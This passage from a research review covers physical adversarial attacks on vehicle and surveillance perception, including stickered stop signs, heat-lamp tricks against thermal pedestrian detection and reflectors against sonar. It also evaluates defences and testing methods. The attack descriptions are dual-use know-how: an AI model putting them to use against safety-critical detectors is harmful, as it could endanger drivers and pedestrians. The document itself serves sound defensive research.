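The available data differ just as much. MSTAR contains hundreds of images of each vehicle, so Lemeire's group could design an attack on some views and test it on others. The only open SAS collection in Aubard's review has no labelled mines, and researchers therefore could not use it to repeat the experiment.

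### What might carry over

A few of the radar findings probably apply to sonar because they depend on features that the two sensors share. For example, faint pixel noise is hard to reproduce in the physical scene for either sensor. An attack designed for one viewing direction is also likely to weaken when the target is imaged from another, probably by more in sonar.

Carefully placed reflectors could plausibly fool a synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) classifier more often than randomly placed ones, but this is less certain. Reflectors could change the large bright areas that some SAS networks rely on, but they would leave the object's shadow in place.

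The fooling rates should not carry over to sonar, because they depend on the MSTAR vehicles, the classifiers and the assumed brightness of the reflectors, all of which would be different underwater. Sonar tests would have to measure how bright a submerged reflector looks, how well the change persists in a second survey, and whether an optimised layout still works better than a random one.

Blanford and Williams's in-air sonar could help with the last of these, but it would probably overstate how well the attack works underwater, because a reflector in air behaves more like a radar reflector than like one on the seabed.

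## From misread images to system failures, and defences

Most success rates for physical attacks measure how often images are misread, but a car or surveillance system rarely acts on one image. Its software usually combines detections over time, may compare several sensors, and sometimes passes the result to a person. An attack has to succeed despite these steps to make the system fail.

### Ten frames in a row

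Tracking software links detections of the same object across successive frames. To tolerate occasional errors, it usually keeps an object for several frames after the detector loses it. Suppose a tracker deletes an object after ten successive misses, and an attack hides the object in 80% of frames. If the outcomes in each frame are independent, the chance of hiding the object in ten given frames in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. If they are perfectly correlated, the attack works in all ten frames or in none, and the chance is 80%.

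Correlation has the opposite effect on an attack that creates a false object, if the system reacts to a single detection:

| Attacker's goal, with 80% success per frame | Independent frames | Perfectly correlated frames |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object in all ten frames | 10.7% | 80% |
| Create a false object in at least one of ten | over 99.99% | 80% |

Real frames fall in between. Suppose a hiding attack always works in sunshine but works in only 60% of frames in shade, and half of all encounters happen in each. The average is still 80%, but the chance of ten successive misses is now about 50%, almost entirely because of the sunny encounters. Longer encounters also help the attacker. At an 80% miss rate, 30 independent frames have a 49% chance of including ten successive misses, though these may come when they do no harm.

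Other sensors may detect what a camera misses. Radar can still register a car, for example, although it can't read a road sign. Human review helps more against false alarms than against hidden objects, because a guard who checks only the alarms never learns about a person the software missed. A driver can usually still read a stop sign with stickers on it, so hiding the sign from driver-assistance software matters most when the driver relies on that software.

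### Stop signs in a driving simulator

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether stop-sign attacks would make a self-driving car break the law. The detectors are now old, but the study explains why success on single images can be misleading. They printed full-size attacked signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often four detectors missed them in each of nine distance ranges. They then simulated a car driven by tracking, planning and control software, dropping stop-sign detections at the measured rates.

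In ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car cross the stop line. Yet the most successful attack had hidden the sign from YOLOv2 an average of 71.2% of the time across the nine distance ranges.

That average is a poor measure of the attack's effect, because YOLOv2 could not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The study's figures for the plain sign, averaged in the same way, give a miss rate of 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

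The attacks were also weak at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. YOLOv3 still detected one of the attacked signs in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the car was already tracking that sign when it had to brake.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks for the distances between the point where a detector first finds the sign and the point where the car must brake. Earlier attacks had sampled all sign sizes equally during optimisation, but the researchers changed the mix because small signs appear in many more frames than large ones. A sign's width in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames showing the sign at a given size is proportional to 1/s².

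For one attack on YOLOv5, these changes raised the average success rate from 41.0% to 62.3%. The share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose from 0% to 80% at 30 mph and to 100% at 35 mph. The moderate rise in average success had a large effect on driving because it came at the distances that determine whether the car crosses the line.

The zeros for the original attacks are uncertain, because no violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The simulator also seems to have dropped each detection independently. If real misses cluster, long gaps will be more common than in the simulation. One tracker setting tested kept a sign until it had been missing for 40 frames. If frames are independent, an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames will cause misses in all 40 only 1.5% of the time.

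An older attack did cause simulated accidents when the target was a pedestrian. This attack, a T-shirt patch tested on stored images, led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned version caused them in 82%.

### Road signs and cars on the market

The same group later tested real cars, borrowing or renting four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, describes the tests. The group reproduced three published hiding attacks, optimised each against two public detectors and put the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so the attacks had to transfer from the public detectors to the cars' own systems.

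Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. The researchers tested each one three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in bright afternoon light. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The patterns had no effect in 28 combinations and worked in all three runs in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% reported in the original papers.

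The group estimates that these results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it includes all the cars sold by five brands, while the group tested one model from each of four brands.

Part of the explanation may be that the cars keep signs in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. These cars need only a second of recognition to store a sign, so an attack meant to hide one has to work throughout the approach, while an attack meant to make the car report a false sign has to work for only a second.

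The researchers express this by dividing the approach into stretches just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If fⱼ is the attack's success rate in stretch j, the chances of success are

hiding a sign: ∏ fⱼ

creating a false sign: 1 − ∏ (1 − fⱼ).

If the chance of success is 80% in each of five stretches, a hiding attack, which must succeed in all five, works 33% of the time, while a false sign, which needs to succeed in only one, works 99.97% of the time. When the formula for hiding attacks was applied to measured success rates, one attack's rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1% and another's from 56.8% to 6.6%. The formulas treat the stretches as independent, so they underestimate the success rate of a hiding attack whose successes tend to occur in the same drives.

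However, memory does not explain the car tests very well, because the only car that any of the six stop-sign patterns fooled had this memory, and the car without it resisted all six. The patterns' poor transfer to the cars' own models may matter at least as much.

The slow speed also helped the cars, since a camera approaching at 5 mph has five times as long to recognise a sign as one at 25 mph. Even with three failures in three runs, the true success rate could be as high as 63%. The test included no signs with random stickers, but four of the six optimised patterns had no effect on the car that the other two fooled, so covering part of the sign was not enough to fool it.

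### Heat in front of a thermal camera

Repeated views offer little protection when the same disturbance affects every frame. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested whether the lost contrast and dark marks they had measured in thermal cameras could mislead a vehicle's obstacle detection. They used an ordinary heat lamp, whose radiation can also reflect inside the lens and create a ghost on the opposite side of the image. If the heat source has a human outline, a detector may classify the mark or ghost as a pedestrian. The attacker needs neither an optimised pattern nor access to the detector.

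The researchers tested three cameras outdoors with three detectors. These are the results from a car travelling at 40 km/h:

| Error | Boson camera | T2S camera | XK-C130 camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrian missed | 100% | 93–100% | 43–78% |
| Dark mark detected as a pedestrian | at least 55% | at least 92% | at least 84% |

Ghosts were harder to produce from a moving vehicle. At 2.5 km/h, they fooled the detectors 24 to 76% of the time.

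In a stationary test at night, the detectors found the pedestrian at least 96% of the time without the lamp, so the lamp clearly caused the misses. But the researchers set the Boson camera's contrast processing for that test to behave as it would in a scene with widely varied temperatures, so the 100% miss rate may not apply to other scenes or settings.

The study measured detection errors rather than braking or steering. Still, these errors are almost perfectly correlated from frame to frame, because the lamp weakens the contrast in every frame while it is in view, and a dark mark can remain for minutes. A tracker might recognise the mark because it does not move, whereas a real pedestrian changes size and position in the image as the car approaches.

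Adding a visible-light camera helped only partly. When the researchers inserted the dark marks into stored thermal images and left the visible images unchanged, one fused detector still reported false pedestrians in up to 56% of cases and another in up to 70%.

Bhupathiraju's group proposes three changes to the camera's processing. The first ignores narrow spikes in the distribution of brightness values when setting the contrast, which let Faster R-CNN again find a pedestrian beside the lamp in 96 to 100% of frames. The second stops correcting a pixel when its estimated error has risen for too long. It suppressed the mark in a recorded sequence, and the detector could still find a person who had stood in front of the camera for five minutes. The third detects very hot regions and darkens the places where their ghosts would appear, which suppressed every ghost in the test.

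All three defences rely on assumptions about what a malicious heat source looks like, so a fair test should include sources designed to resemble harmless ones. The ghost filter could also darken a real pedestrian who appeared opposite a hot exhaust pipe. The researchers point out that people are not hot enough to trigger the filter, but here the exhaust would trigger it.

### Training on attacks

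Changes to camera processing address particular weaknesses. A more general defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to a model's training data. For physical attacks, these images should show the altered objects at different distances, angles and light levels.

Adversarial training relies on future attacks resembling those in the training data. In the radar tests by Peng's group, a classifier trained on pixel noise resisted similar noise but failed on most images with added scatterers. The training can also have side effects: the retrained sonar detector in *ROSAR* found fewer harbour walls. An informed attacker would optimise a new pattern against the retrained model, so researchers evaluating the defence should do the same, because the old patterns only test whether the model has learned to handle those patterns.

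Ordinary variation in the training data may also help. In the heat-lamp study, YOLOv8's accuracy fell more gradually than that of the other two detectors as the lamp got hotter. The researchers suspect this is because its training included random changes in brightness and contrast, but the detectors also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

### Finding and masking a patch

Other defences search the image for a patch and cover or replace it before running the detector. They assume that a patch looks different from the rest of the scene. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 patch defences, using 94 patches inserted into stored photographs. The table gives the average precision for people across 11 detectors, out of 100:

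| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | |
| NutNet | Looks for regions unlike normal images | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Uses a segmentation model | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Uses a detector trained on patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Looks for abrupt changes in texture | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Zmask | Uses known properties of patches | 56.7 | 6.4 |

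The best three defences score almost the same on average, but some are more practical than others. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, while NutNet takes 71 milliseconds, or about 14 images a second. A defence can also lower the score. On YOLOv7, attacked images scored 65.1 without a defence and 63.7 with NutNet.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet was better at preventing successful attacks. Zheng's group also argues that naturalistic patches are hard to defend against mainly because they differ from the patches used to train defences, and less because they lack fine, sharp texture. Training on the group's more varied collection improved existing defences by about 15 points.

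For a physical test, the group photographed 30 printed patches at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and from many angles. The defences performed worst within 30° of a head-on view, where average precision was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. The test produced 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch, so it couldn't cover every combination of conditions.

An attacker who knows about the defence can optimise a patch to fool the detector even after masking. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, although defences with complex or random components hold up better. The scores in the table come from patches designed against the detectors alone, so they probably overstate the protection against an informed attacker.

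### Comparing frames and sensors

A system can also look for contradictions, such as a vehicle that disappears in the middle of an empty road. This works if the attacker can't produce a consistent error for long enough. To test this defence, researchers should optimise the attack over whole video sequences, with the tracker included, and record what the complete system does.

Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against hiding attacks only has to reveal the sign during one stretch of the approach, because the car stores signs it has detected. A defence against false signs has to work in every stretch, because the car can store a false sign too.

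Comparing sensors works as a defence only if an attacker can't fool them all consistently. The clothing that evaded both visible and thermal cameras shows that adding a second camera doesn't guarantee protection. LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar provide more independent evidence because neither relies on an object's colour or temperature. However, Bhupathiraju's group notes that fog and rain reduce LiDAR's range and accuracy, and that radar lacks fine spatial detail. Fog is one of the main reasons for fitting a thermal camera, so the other sensors may be least useful in the conditions where its output needs checking.

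### Certified defences

A certified defence includes a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the model's output. Many such defences classify several copies of an image, each with a different area masked. If the masks cover every possible patch position, the patch is completely hidden in at least one copy.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, calculate how many masks this takes. A mask M pixels wide completely covers a patch P pixels wide only if the patch's centre lies within a central strip of width M − P. An image L pixels wide therefore needs

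⌈ L / (M − P) ⌉

masks in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. Take an image 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, which covers about 2% of the image. With masks 100 pixels wide, the defence needs four in each direction, or 16 altogether. Each mask hides a fifth of the image, so the classifier must be able to recognise the object from what remains.

The software then has to determine which masked copies give the correct label. An earlier method, PatchCleanser, applies a second round of masks, so the computation grows with the square of the number of masks. CertMask uses one round and arranges the masks so that exactly k of them cover each possible patch. If the labels for the masked copies differ, it returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if no label does.

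This rule seems to leave a gap, because it returns the wrong label if a patch lets the correct label appear slightly more than k times while a wrong label keeps the majority. Lyu and colleagues say they have proved their certification conditions, but a practical test should still include patches designed to exploit the voting rule.

On stored images, CertMask's certified accuracy was up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a method guarantees that no patch of the assumed size can change its correct answer.

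The guarantee covers one rectangular patch of known size, and the tests used patches of at most 3% of the image. In a picture cropped to a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, a 0.4-metre patch covers about 19%. The guarantee does not cover the insulated coat, which has many separate squares, or the fully wrapped car. An attacker can exceed these limits by using a larger patch or several patches.

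CertMask applies only to classifiers. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), DetectorGuard was the first defence to give detectors provable protection against patches that hide objects, and it reduced normal performance by less than 1%. DetectorGuard's guarantee holds only if the patch stays within certain limits.

Some certified defences raise a warning instead of recovering the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes what may be the first test of such defences against actual patch attacks. In one comparison, the paper's own method had a success rate of 94%, compared with 67.2% for one group of alternatives and 6.4 to 49.4% for another. The proofs alone don't show how these methods perform on images they can't certify. *MRCert* (October 2026) proposes a way to certify images that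 already contain a patch, the situation a deployed system would face.

### What a sound physical test includes

A sound test compares an unaltered object, an optimised one and several random patterns made from the same material, under the same conditions. The unaltered object shows how often the detector fails without an attack. Testing one would have exposed the problem with the 71.2% figure for YOLOv2. The random patterns show how much of the effect comes from optimisation, as they did for the car stickers.

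Researchers should set the detection threshold and define success before collecting results, because either choice can change the success rate. They should also set a defence's thresholds in advance, since the detector for near-infrared projection needed different settings for parked and moving cameras.

Researchers should report results separately for each distance and angle, and state the camera's focal length. An average can hide a failure at the one distance that matters, such as just before a car must brake. They should also test the attack on models that were not used to design it. If the system has a defence, they should optimise the attack again with that defence included.

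Repeated trials need to be separate encounters, because neighbouring video frames are so similar. If the average correlation between frames is ρ, then n frames provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a video of 200 frames is worth about two independent frames. Ten separate drives would tell researchers much more, especially with different weather, prints and drivers. Even then, ten successes in ten drives would only show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 74%. Showing that it is above 95% takes 59 successes without a failure.

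Researchers should report every trial, including combinations that never worked. The most informative result of the commercial sign test was that 28 combinations had no effect. For moving systems, they should also report the longest run of errors in each encounter and how the vehicle or alarm responded.
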